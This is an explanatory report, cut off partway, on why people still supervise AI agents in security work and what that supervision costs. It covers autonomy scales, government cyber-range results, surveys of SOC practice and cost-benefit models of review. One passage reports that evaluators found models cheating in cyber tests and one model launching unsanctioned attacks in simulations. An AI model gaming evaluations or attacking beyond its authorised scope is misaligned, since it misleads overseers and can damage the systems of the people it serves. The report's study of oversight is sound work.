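# Human supervision of AI agents in cybersecurity: why it persists, what it costs and what would justify reducing it

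## Security work, AI agents and the forms of human supervision

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data against people who want to steal, damage or take control of them. For decades, skilled people made nearly all the judgments in this work, helped by tools that ran fixed checks. Companies and governments now also give parts of it to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a security console. Agents can find flaws in software, write repairs, investigate alarms and break into test networks with little help, but people still check much of this work before it takes effect. Checking takes time from scarce staff, and attackers can sometimes take advantage of the delay. Whether it is worthwhile depends first on what kind of work the agent is doing and who has to answer for the result.

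### Four kinds of security work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that lets an attacker do something the owner never intended. A researcher finds the flaw and shows that it is real, usually with an exploit, a short program or series of steps that uses it. A developer then writes a patch, a code change that removes the flaw and ideally breaks nothing else. The work ends when the patch has been released and the organisations that run the software have installed it. In an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, the maintainer, who looks after the project, decides whether to accept the patch. In a company, the team that owns the code makes that decision, and operations staff decide separately when to install the patch.

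Engineers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used several models to search a staging copy of the institute's research platform for faulty settings. In the two-week exercise, which AISI described in July 2026, they found and fixed several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. The volume is far larger at the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system. It patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, or more than thirty a day, according to a speech by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

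A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Before it starts, the client signs a document that sets the scope, meaning the systems the testers may target and the actions they may take. At the end, the client gets a report listing each weakness, the evidence for it, its seriousness and a suggested repair. The lead tester normally signs the report. The authorisation matters as much as the report, since the same actions without it would usually be a crime.

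The daily work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, is investigating alerts. Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects something unusual, such as a login from a new country. An analyst gathers the related records and does triage, sorting real alerts from false ones and urgent ones from minor ones. The analyst then reaches a verdict, with reasons, and either closes the alert as harmless or passes it to a senior colleague. As a result, often only one person has reviewed an alert that is closed as harmless.

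Incident response begins once an alert turns out to be a real attack. The responders start with containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Then they remove the attacker's programs and access and restore the systems. They have finished when the attacker has no way back in and normal operations have resumed. An incident lead directs the work, but a step that interrupts the business, like shutting down a payment system, usually needs the consent of the manager responsible for that system. Waiting for that consent can greatly increase the damage, because the attacker keeps moving.

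A single exercise can involve several of these jobs. Testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) broke into two operators of critical infrastructure and gained control of the domain, the central system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers. The Hacker News reported in *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) that only one operator's SOC detected and contained the initial intrusion. Because people also miss intrusions, a fair judgement of an agent has to compare it with the staff who would otherwise do the job.

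### Where a person can step in

An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools it may use, and produces a command. A surrounding program runs the command and feeds the output back to the model, which produces the next command. The loop continues, sometimes for hours, until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. What the agent can reach depends on the accounts and tools that someone has connected to the program. Human supervision means that a person approves, watches or audits what happens in this loop, or can stop it.

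When each action requires approval, a person is "in the loop" and the program holds every command until they agree to it. *Sage* (Van Tuyl, 2026) describes an assistant of this type for security tests that assume an attacker is already inside. The assistant runs within Mythic, a platform testers use to control the machines they have entered. It plans tasks, uses a program that maps which accounts can reach which systems, and waits for the operator's approval.

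In live watching, the person is "on the loop", which means the agent acts without asking while the person watches and can intervene. This works only if the person can read and understand the actions about as fast as the agent takes them. In a later audit, the person is "out of the loop" and reviews a report or log after the agent has acted. An audit cannot prevent the mistake it uncovers, but people can use it to repair the damage if the action was reversible, and to change what the agent is allowed to do next time.

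The power to halt an agent is separate from all of these. A manager may have a working off switch and still learn of the problem a day too late to use it. Halting can also be risky in security work, because stopping an agent halfway through containment may leave half the infected machines connected.

Real arrangements mix these forms. The company XBOW advertised its AI security tester, also called XBOW, as needing no human input. The system topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a marketplace where firms pay for reports of security flaws. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) pointed out that XBOW's security staff had reviewed the reports before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The system ran its attacks without asking for approval at every step, but people approved the submission of reports, the one action outsiders would see. Knowing that "a human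 is in the loop" is therefore of little use without knowing which action the human approves.

### Scales of autonomy

Aviation and industrial control faced the same question long before AI agents existed. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level, from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to object before the computer acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

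The split into functions suits security work well because a SOC can let software collect and analyse records at a very high level of automation while keeping server isolation at level 5. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed that designers choose a level by looking first at its effect on the people involved, including their workload, grasp of the situation and tendency to grow complacent, and then at the machine's reliability and how serious a wrong outcome would be.

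Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist who develops security agents at Alias Robotics, drew up an autonomy scale specifically for security, modelled on the levels carmakers use for self-driving. Its four tasks are planning, scanning for flaws, exploiting them and mitigating them (applying countermeasures).

| Level in Mayoral-Vilches's scale | The software's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no tools | None | Everything, which is impossible in practice |
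| 1, manual tools | Runs the commands it receives | Makes every decision |
| 2, assisted by a language model | Suggests plans | Carries out and supervises every action |
| 3, semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits in well-defined cases | Validates results, handles unusual cases and mitigation |
| 4, "cybersecurity AIs" | Performs all four tasks | Oversees the work |
| 5, autonomous | Performs all four tasks in all conditions | None |

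His main complaint was that sellers confuse automation with autonomy. Automation, in his usage, follows set steps. A factory robot repeats the same weld, and an older web scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known pattern. Autonomy means choosing the steps. An agent can decide which part of a website looks promising, write an exploit for it and change its approach if the exploit fails. In the 2000 model, "automation" has a broader meaning and covers any function that a machine takes over from a person. The distinction between automation and autonomy matters because a buyer who mistakes a fixed-step tool for an autonomous one may stop supervising it just before it encounters a case its steps don't cover.

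In June 2025 Mayoral-Vilches placed the best systems at levels 3 and 4, and agents have improved a great deal since. That improvement makes a weakness in the scale more visible. Levels 4 and 5 list the same four tasks, so much of the difference between them is whether a person still oversees the work. Mayoral-Vilches held that any point at which a person can veto the result rules out level 5, even if the review comes later. On that definition, a company that keeps its reviewers keeps its agent below level 5, however good the agent becomes. The level therefore describes how people and software work together and is not a measure of the agent's skill.

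### Capability, reliability and trust

People often confuse capability, reliability and trust when they argue about whether an agent still needs supervision. Capability is whether the agent can do a task at all. Reliability is how often it does the task right. Trust is whether the person responsible will let it act unchecked, so it depends partly on that person and the organisation.

The clearest recent evidence on capability comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier ranges, but did not plant one in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's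 builders had worked through the likely threats and put the design through a security review.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs without human help. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer model's runs were cheaper because they were faster. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI considers the result support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the two models. One way for a model to reach that threshold, as OpenAI defines it, is to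 devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make the public version refuse or limit help with hacking. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. Automated defences were running, but nobody was watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore gives no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with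 active defenders for much the same reason. However, AISI regards the result as a minimum and expects that the models can do more than the range required.

Other gaps matter more for supervision. A success rate counts the runs that reached the goal but not the needless or harmful actions along the way, which the owner of a working hospital network would ask about. An attacker can fail at twenty routes and still get in through one, but an agent that closes alerts fails each time it dismisses a real attack. The $168 also excludes the cost of paying a person to check 15 hours of an agent's work.

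Even the perfect score is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still win twelve runs in a row about once in twenty tries, and all twelve runs took place on the same network. Other results show the gap between capability and reliability more clearly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier AISI range with 32 steps. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Small error rates compound over long tasks. If each of 32 steps worked 96% of the time, with no second tries, the whole chain would work about 27% of the time.

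Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar figures for a current model. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once, which is a measure of capability. On FrontierCyber, a harder set that uses real software and hardware, its success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and it solved none in the top class. AISI's measurements also distinguish capability from reliability. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute calculates this at both 50% and 80% reliability. The estimate therefore depends on what failure rate is acceptable.

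Trust does not automatically follow from either of these. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker whose agent crashes a server has lost little, but a defender who lets an agent take the same server offline has to explain the decision to everyone who depended on it.

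Good conduct is also distinct from skill. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A more capable agent can therefore give its owner new reasons for caution. Surveys can measure how much freedom security teams actually grant agents, but what evidence should change their minds is a separate question.

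### What a binding constraint is

Some economists argue that human checking, rather than the machines' ability, now limits the value of work like this. They say checking has become the binding constraint, meaning that loosening it, with all else fixed, would raise the value produced. Suppose a washing machine finishes a load in half an hour and a dryer takes an hour and a half. In three hours, the washer can handle six loads and the dryer only two. The dryer is the binding constraint, so a second dryer would double the number of dry loads, while a faster washer would add none. With three dryers, drying would keep pace with washing, and a fourth would add nothing because the washer would then be the binding constraint.

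An agent that reports vulnerabilities and a maintainer who reviews them form a similar line. If the maintainer is the slow stage, a better agent mostly lengthens the review queue, unless its reports are also quicker to check. A long queue in front of the maintainer does not prove the economists' claim, because installing patches may be even slower. Patches protect nobody until someone installs them, so in that case faster review would only move the backlog from review to installation.

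## How much autonomy security teams give AI agents today

In 2026 most security teams that use AI let it collect and analyse evidence freely, but a person still approves most actions that change a system. A minority let agents take low-risk steps alone, and very few say they leave an agent almost unsupervised. This evidence comes mainly from surveys, many of them paid for by companies that sell security products. The surveys' headline figures on adoption range from 25% to 95%, largely because their questions differed.

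### What security teams report

For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences, surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025. When asked how much autonomy AI had in their SOC, 14% said it could act independently, including taking some steps to fix a problem. 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. These answers are a year old, and agents have become much more capable since.

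*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), published in August, gives a finer breakdown from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Kohgadai works for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst for SOCs. Among respondents, 44% had the AI recommend actions for a person to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, 13% also allowed medium-risk actions, and 13% limited it to reading records and triage. None gave it full autonomy. That finding deserves some weight because it does little to help Prophet sell autonomous analysts.

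By Prophet's figures, 43% let AI take at least some actions alone, about three times Darktrace's 14%. Teams may have given AI more autonomy in the months between the surveys, but the answer options also differed. For example, a team that lets its agent quarantine suspicious emails but requires approval for everything else could reasonably have told Darktrace that its AI acts with approval and told Prophet that it automates low-risk actions. Prophet's sample is also small, since only 40% of its respondents, about 100 people, were already running AI in their SOC.

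The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, ran two surveys with commercial sponsors. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covered 536 practitioners whose organisations used AI or planned to. The share using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year. Of those users, 7% called their deployment "fully autonomous", which SANS defined as operating with very little oversight.

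*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covered 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. When asked "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?", 36% answered yes, while 43% said they used such tools outside the defined workflow. For that 43%, how closely the AI is supervised may depend on each analyst's habits, because the SOC has not set out where the AI fits in or who checks its output.

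### Why the headline figures disagree

Four surveys from October and November 2026 seem to contradict one another. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) described security teams as mostly working without agents, whereas *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) described the technology as mainstream. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) found companies reluctant to let AI act without their approval, but *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) found that most already let it do so in some cases.

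| Reported by | Sponsor and respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec, 9 October | Riverbed, which sells network monitoring; leaders and technical specialists | Whether their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval | 77% yes |
| Palmer, 13 October | Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence; security teams | Use of AI agents in active cyber defence | 25% use them, 20% have a closed pilot, 35% are considering them, 20% have no plans |
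| Zorz, 22 October | Apparently Illumio, which sells tools that limit access; 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Whether AI now takes decisions and actions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% yes |
| Kelly, 11 November | Dropzone AI, which sells AI analysts for SOCs; security teams | Use of AI in the SOC | 39% in full production, 39% for autonomous investigations |

The surveys disagree partly because they count different things as AI. Flashpoint's 25% refers to agents, while Crowley's figures cover any AI or machine-learning tool, including a chatbot that explains a log entry. The consulting firm EY found that 95% of security leaders were deploying AI in security operations, but 67% of respondents were still in pilot mode. In Darktrace's survey, 67% said their security products included agents, but Darktrace suspected that some respondents had misidentified the types of AI they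 were using.

The 70% and 77% figures are compatible because they measure different things, though both concern AI across the whole company. The 70% are companies that have dropped approval for some actions, perhaps only password resets, while the 77% are uneasy about dropping it for operational decisions. If both surveys had covered the same companies, at least 47% would have fitted both descriptions, since 70 and 77 add up to 147. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) overstated the second result with a headline in which 77% "require" human approval, rather than hesitate to go without it.

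Leaders also give different answers from the people who work with the tools. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said AI could act independently in their SOC, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Only 5% of the officers said it just made recommendations, compared with 27% of the analysts. Among Riverbed's respondents, technical specialists favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did. In a PagerDuty survey reported in APMdigest's *75% of Companies Consider AI Essential to Operations*, 81% of executives trusted agents to act for the company in a crisis such as an outage or security event. Analysts handle the alerts, so their answers are probably the better guide to what happens on a shift.

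Commercial interest can affect which questions a sponsor asks. Dropzone AI and Prophet benefit if customers think rival companies already use AI analysts, and a company that sells access controls benefits if customers think agents are becoming hard to control. A single headline percentage is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much to supervise agents, even if it is accurate.

### Practice by type of action

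Teams have relaxed approval most for reading and investigating. Even the most cautious 13% of Prophet's respondents let AI read records and do triage. People tend to check the agent's final verdict instead of each search. In Kohgadai's results, 57% required a person to review every verdict before an alert was closed, 40% had senior analysts check a sample, 19% relied on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% had no formal process. Up to 43% may therefore let an agent close some alerts before anyone has read its reasoning.

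Practitioners' confidence in AI depends on the kind of judgement it makes. Bromiley reported that when SANS asked practitioners where they were confident in AI's security decisions "without human interaction", 49% chose classifying threats, 37% chose alert triage, 37% chose incident response and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. Only 7% of AI users called their deployment fully autonomous, so practitioners are evidently more ready to express confidence in AI acting alone than to let it do so.

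When an investigation calls for action, the AI agent most commonly recommends a step and a person carries it out. General IT departments work similarly. The analyst firm EMA found that 63% required human approval before acting on AI recommendations.

Practice varies most in containment. Palmer reported that some Flashpoint respondents use agents to block internet addresses and update blacklists, steps that staff can usually undo in minutes. In wider IT operations, software already restarts services, isolates risky devices and applies patches without waiting for approval, according to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*. The risk of isolating a device depends on what the device does. Cutting off an employee's laptop might interrupt one person's work for an afternoon, while cutting off a hospital's records server could delay treatment.

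Changes to production systems, the live systems that customers and staff depend on, still usually need a person's approval, though many companies plan to relax this. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of organisations already deploying autonomous agents said they allowed certain production changes based on automated tests alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year. The July figure was 75%. A 19-point fall in one month is too steep to reflect policy changes alone, and the two groups of respondents may have differed. The 56% also includes companies that are still building these systems, so the share that lets agents make such changes today must be lower.

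Roughly three in ten of the organisations in Zorz's article would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production system with nobody checking its work. Autonomy is more common across companies generally. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, though this figure covers all company AI rather than SOCs specifically.

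### What people do when an agent asks

Usage records avoid some of the problems of surveys because they show what people did. The largest published set comes from the AI developer Anthropic and mainly concerns Claude Code, the software-writing agent it sells, so Anthropic has an interest in the results. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action.

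New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic attributes this pattern to people moving from approving every step (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong (human on the loop). It acknowledged that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

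Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls, the individual actions of agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as searching unaided for ways to exploit unknown flaws. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

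By August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans no longer asked for human approval by default and instead used an automated check that blocks risky actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% could mean that nearly all the actions were harmless or that people had stopped reading the requests, a form of approval fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

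These records apply best to security work done in code, such as finding flaws and writing patches. Developers can test a patch and discard it if it fails. But an agent that disables an account during an attack acts on a live system, so a mistake locks people out immediately. Nearly half of the tool calls in the February study came from software engineering, and several of the riskiest groups of actions, which included sensitive security work, seemed to be tests rather than real operations. Anthropic also expected people to hand over control more slowly in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. This is true of much alert investigation, because an analyst who doubts a verdict may have to search the same records again.

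### Why teams hold back

Security leaders most readily cite fear of error as their reason for limiting agents' autonomy. One of Flashpoint's respondents said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), conducted for a company that sells security agents, covered 100 security leaders. Although 84% thought agents should do first-level SOC work, only 22% were ready to automate it fully. Their worries included unintended or harmful actions (71%), wrong or invented answers (69%) and action based on incomplete data (57%).

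Their experience gives some grounds for this. About two-thirds of the practitioners in Bromiley's survey said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The most commonly named challenge in offensive testing, chosen by 52%, was preventing automated attacks from damaging production systems. Help Net Security reported that 68% of 1,500 IT professionals had seen AI invent something that could have affected operations. Most of these said their team caught the errors in time, but 16% of the whole sample said some got through.

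Another worry is whether anyone can reconstruct what an agent did and why. In Zorz's article, 84% of decision-makers said they knew how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Darktrace found that 74% of respondents were limiting AI's autonomy in the SOC until it could explain its output better, although 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. The two Darktrace answers are compatible if the explanations are good enough for an analyst's everyday work but not detailed enough for an investigation after an incident.

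Concerns about audit and compliance can outrank concerns about accuracy. In Prophet's survey, 44% of respondents named data privacy and the use of their data to train models as a barrier, 41% named lack of explainability and 32% named accuracy compared with human investigators. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* describes a survey of senior executives across many industries, in which 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. Making an agent more accurate would do little to address these concerns if its records remained poor.

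A SOC with too few skilled analysts for its alerts has a reason to automate, but it also has fewer people who can tell when the agent is wrong. Crowley found that practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main operational challenge. Crowley also warned of confident, well-formatted output that nobody has the expertise to question. One of Bromiley's respondents feared that analysts who stop practising a task will be unable to take over when the AI fails.

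Blame is harder to measure because the surveys rarely separate it from general concern about governance. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, but that the security team becomes responsible by default when nobody else is named. A security manager in that position has good reason to insist on human approval even for an agent that is usually right, because the manager would be held responsible for a mistaken shutdown even though the company may benefit overall from the time saved.

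Researchers with no product to sell arrive at a similar list. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, drew on published work and three months of weekly discussions at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. They blamed slow adoption on technical limits, operators' distrust, weak governance and the risk that autonomous operations escalate a conflict. Their account is expert judgement rather than measurement, and the concern about escalation matters more to armies than to companies. They also gave a practical reason for Chismon's view that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. In any SOC, defenders have to connect the agent to existing systems, validate it and get several departments to agree.

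## What supervision costs and when it pays

Many security leaders keep a person in charge of an agent's actions because they fear errors, but which actions deserve a check depends on five quantities. The error rate, p, is the chance that a given action is wrong. The harm, H, is the loss if a wrong action takes effect. The review cost, c, is the cost of having a person check one action. The catch rate, q, is the chance that the check stops a wrong action. The delay cost, D, is the expected loss from waiting for the check.

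If nobody checks an action, the expected loss is pH. If a person checks it, the organisation pays for the review and the wait every time, and it still suffers the harm when the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it. The expected cost is then c + D + p(1 − q)H. Checking is the cheaper choice when this is less than pH, which simplifies to:

p > (c + D) / (qH)

The right-hand side is the error rate above which an agent is worth checking.

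### Three worked cases

Suppose a check takes an analyst about half an hour, which costs $50, and stops 80% of wrong actions. Both the cost and the 80% are assumptions, and the share of wrong actions that people actually catch varies widely.

An agent proposes changes to a company's payment system. A bad change would cost $100,000, and delaying a good one until tomorrow would cost nothing. Each review costs $50 and, when the change is bad, prevents $80,000 of harm on average. Review is therefore worthwhile if the agent makes more than one error in 1,600 actions ($50 divided by $80,000). An agent that is right 99.9% of the time errs once in 1,000 actions, so each $50 review prevents $80 of expected harm and is still worth doing.

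Another agent quarantines suspicious emails, and a mistake costs $500 in lost time. If a $50 check saves an average of $400 per mistake, it pays for itself only when the agent is wrong more than 12.5% of the time ($50 divided by $400). Even if the agent were wrong one time in ten, the checks would cost more than they saved.

A third agent proposes disconnecting a server during a live attack. Disconnecting it wrongly would cost $100,000, but waiting for approval gives the attacker a 2% chance of doing another $100,000 of damage, so D is $2,000. The threshold rises to about 2.6%, 41 times the payment system's threshold, even though a mistake costs the same.

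| Case, with an agent that is wrong 1% of the time | Threshold | Expected cost unchecked | Expected cost checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system: H = $100,000, D = 0 | 0.0625% | $1,000 | $250 |
| Email quarantine: H = $500, D = 0 | 12.5% | $5 | $51 |
| Live attack: H = $100,000, D = $2,000 | about 2.6% | $1,000 | $2,250 |

The same agent is therefore worth checking in one job but not in the other two. Checking a highly reliable agent is still worthwhile if a mistake would do enough harm, and it can make sense to let a less reliable agent act alone when delay is harmful. Showing that an agent errs less than once in 1,600 actions would also require checking thousands of its actions.

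In the live attack, the agent could also disconnect the server at once and have a person review the decision soon afterwards. Suppose the reviewer still spots 80% of mistakes, and quickly reconnecting the server avoids 60% of the harm from the mistakes spotted. The expected cost is then $570, compared with $1,000 with no check and $2,250 with prior approval. This works only for actions that people can reverse.

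### What the formula leaves out

The most important simplification is the assumption that reviewers never block a correct action. Real reviewers sometimes do, and a blocked patch leaves a flaw open. Suppose the payment system's reviewer also stops 2% of good changes, at a loss of $5,000 each. That adds about $100 to the cost of each check, and the error rate above which review is worth its cost rises from one in 1,600 to about one in 530.

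The formula also uses a single average for harm, so it understates how much a company should pay for a check if one mistake could bankrupt it. It assigns no cost to mistakes the reviewer catches, although somebody has to redo the work.

Reviewers catch more mistakes when they check for longer, so the catch rate is partly a choice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to reveal a mistake than the one before. In its example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a mistake and ten to repair it, while a missed mistake takes up 600 minutes later. Checking saves time only if the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, reaching about 11.5 minutes for work that is wrong 8.5% of the time.

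As the AI's error rate falls from 8.5% towards 0.85%, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking, and the share of finished work with a mistake in it stays at 0.85%. The better AI saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%. This result depends on the shape of the search curve, and Lijo found that it did not hold with other shapes.

Overestimating the AI's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. In the same example, a reviewer who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses about 33 minutes once the missed mistakes are counted. A reviewer who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer checking briefs of nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer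 checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment gives no direct evidence about people, and the model leaves out the harm from delays, which would increase the losses from too much checking.

The person who decides how carefully to check an AI agent's work may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker weighs personal effort against personal rewards and penalties, which differ from the institution's. Suppose a missed mistake costs the company $100,000 but costs the analyst the equivalent of $1,000 in trouble with a manager, and each check takes $50 worth of the analyst's effort. Checking is then worthwhile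 for the analyst only if the agent is wrong more than 6.25% of the time, so the analyst won't check an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, even though the company would want every action reviewed.

Huang and colleagues also found that, in their model, a slightly better AI or a slightly less skilled reviewer can make a worker suddenly switch from checking everything to checking nothing. A better AI can therefore leave the institution worse off, even though everyone has acted rationally.

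The delay from review also depends on how many other actions are waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard formula from queueing theory to teams that review AI output. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. Every check adds to the wait for the actions behind it. The paper shows that an overloaded team should check only the riskier items and spend less time on each.

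The wait also depends on how much the length of tasks varies. Suppose one task arrives per hour on average, at random times, and a person spends exactly 30 minutes on each. The average wait is 15 minutes. If an AI does the first draft, the person spends six minutes reviewing each task, but one in ten contains a mistake that takes a further two hours to fix. Average human time per task falls to 18 minutes, yet the average wait rises to about 19 minutes, because each long repair delays the tasks behind it. For a busier team that receives 1.8 tasks an hour, the same change cuts the average wait from 135 minutes to about 53. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review and repair together take less human time than doing the work by hand, and if enough of the work goes through the AI.

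### The ceiling on productivity

Even when every check is worthwhile, checking limits how much an agent can raise productivity. If checking each task takes a fraction s of the time a person used to need to do it, output per human hour can rise by at most a factor of 1/s, however fast the agent is. For an analyst who needed 30 minutes to investigate an alert and needs six to check an agent's investigation, s is 0.2, so output per hour can rise at most fivefold.

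Mistakes lower the gain further. If the analyst has to redo one alert in ten from scratch, the average human time per alert is nine minutes and the gain is 3.3 times. With an agent that made no mistakes, the gain would be five times. To exceed that, the analyst would have to check alerts faster or check only some of them.

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to chip design. If writing a design takes 20% of the total time, a tool that writes it 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast tool would make it only 1.25 times as fast. That calculation assumes each step waits for the one before. When steps overlap, a faster tool may save no time, for instance because its output was already waiting for review.

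The cost of checking also limits how many results a budget can cover. *NOVA* (2026) calculates this number by dividing a fixed budget by the combined cost of generating and checking one candidate result. If an agent produces a possible vulnerability for $1 and a person checks it for $50, a budget of $10,000 covers 196 candidates. Making the agent free would raise that to only 200, while halving the cost of the check would raise it to 384.

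Reported speed-ups can look enormous because they leave out the time spent checking. OpenAI announced that AI models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test based on professional work, "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". Lijo compares this with the figure in OpenAI's own paper, which includes the time an expert spends reviewing every output and redoing the failures. By that measure, GPT-5, a 2025 model, made the work 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Even if no output had needed redoing, review time would have limited the gain to 3.6 times, which means checking took about 28% of the time an expert needed to do the work without AI. Newer models fail less often and should come closer to this limit, but they can exceed it only if their work is also quicker to review.

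The ceiling comes from comparing an agent with people doing the same work, so it does not limit the value of work that nobody would have done by hand, such as searching every old program a company owns for flaws. The maximum value of that work depends on how many findings the reviewers can handle and what each is worth.

### An economic theory of verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. It argues that with the spread of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work, the limit on growth will be people's capacity to verify what agents produce.

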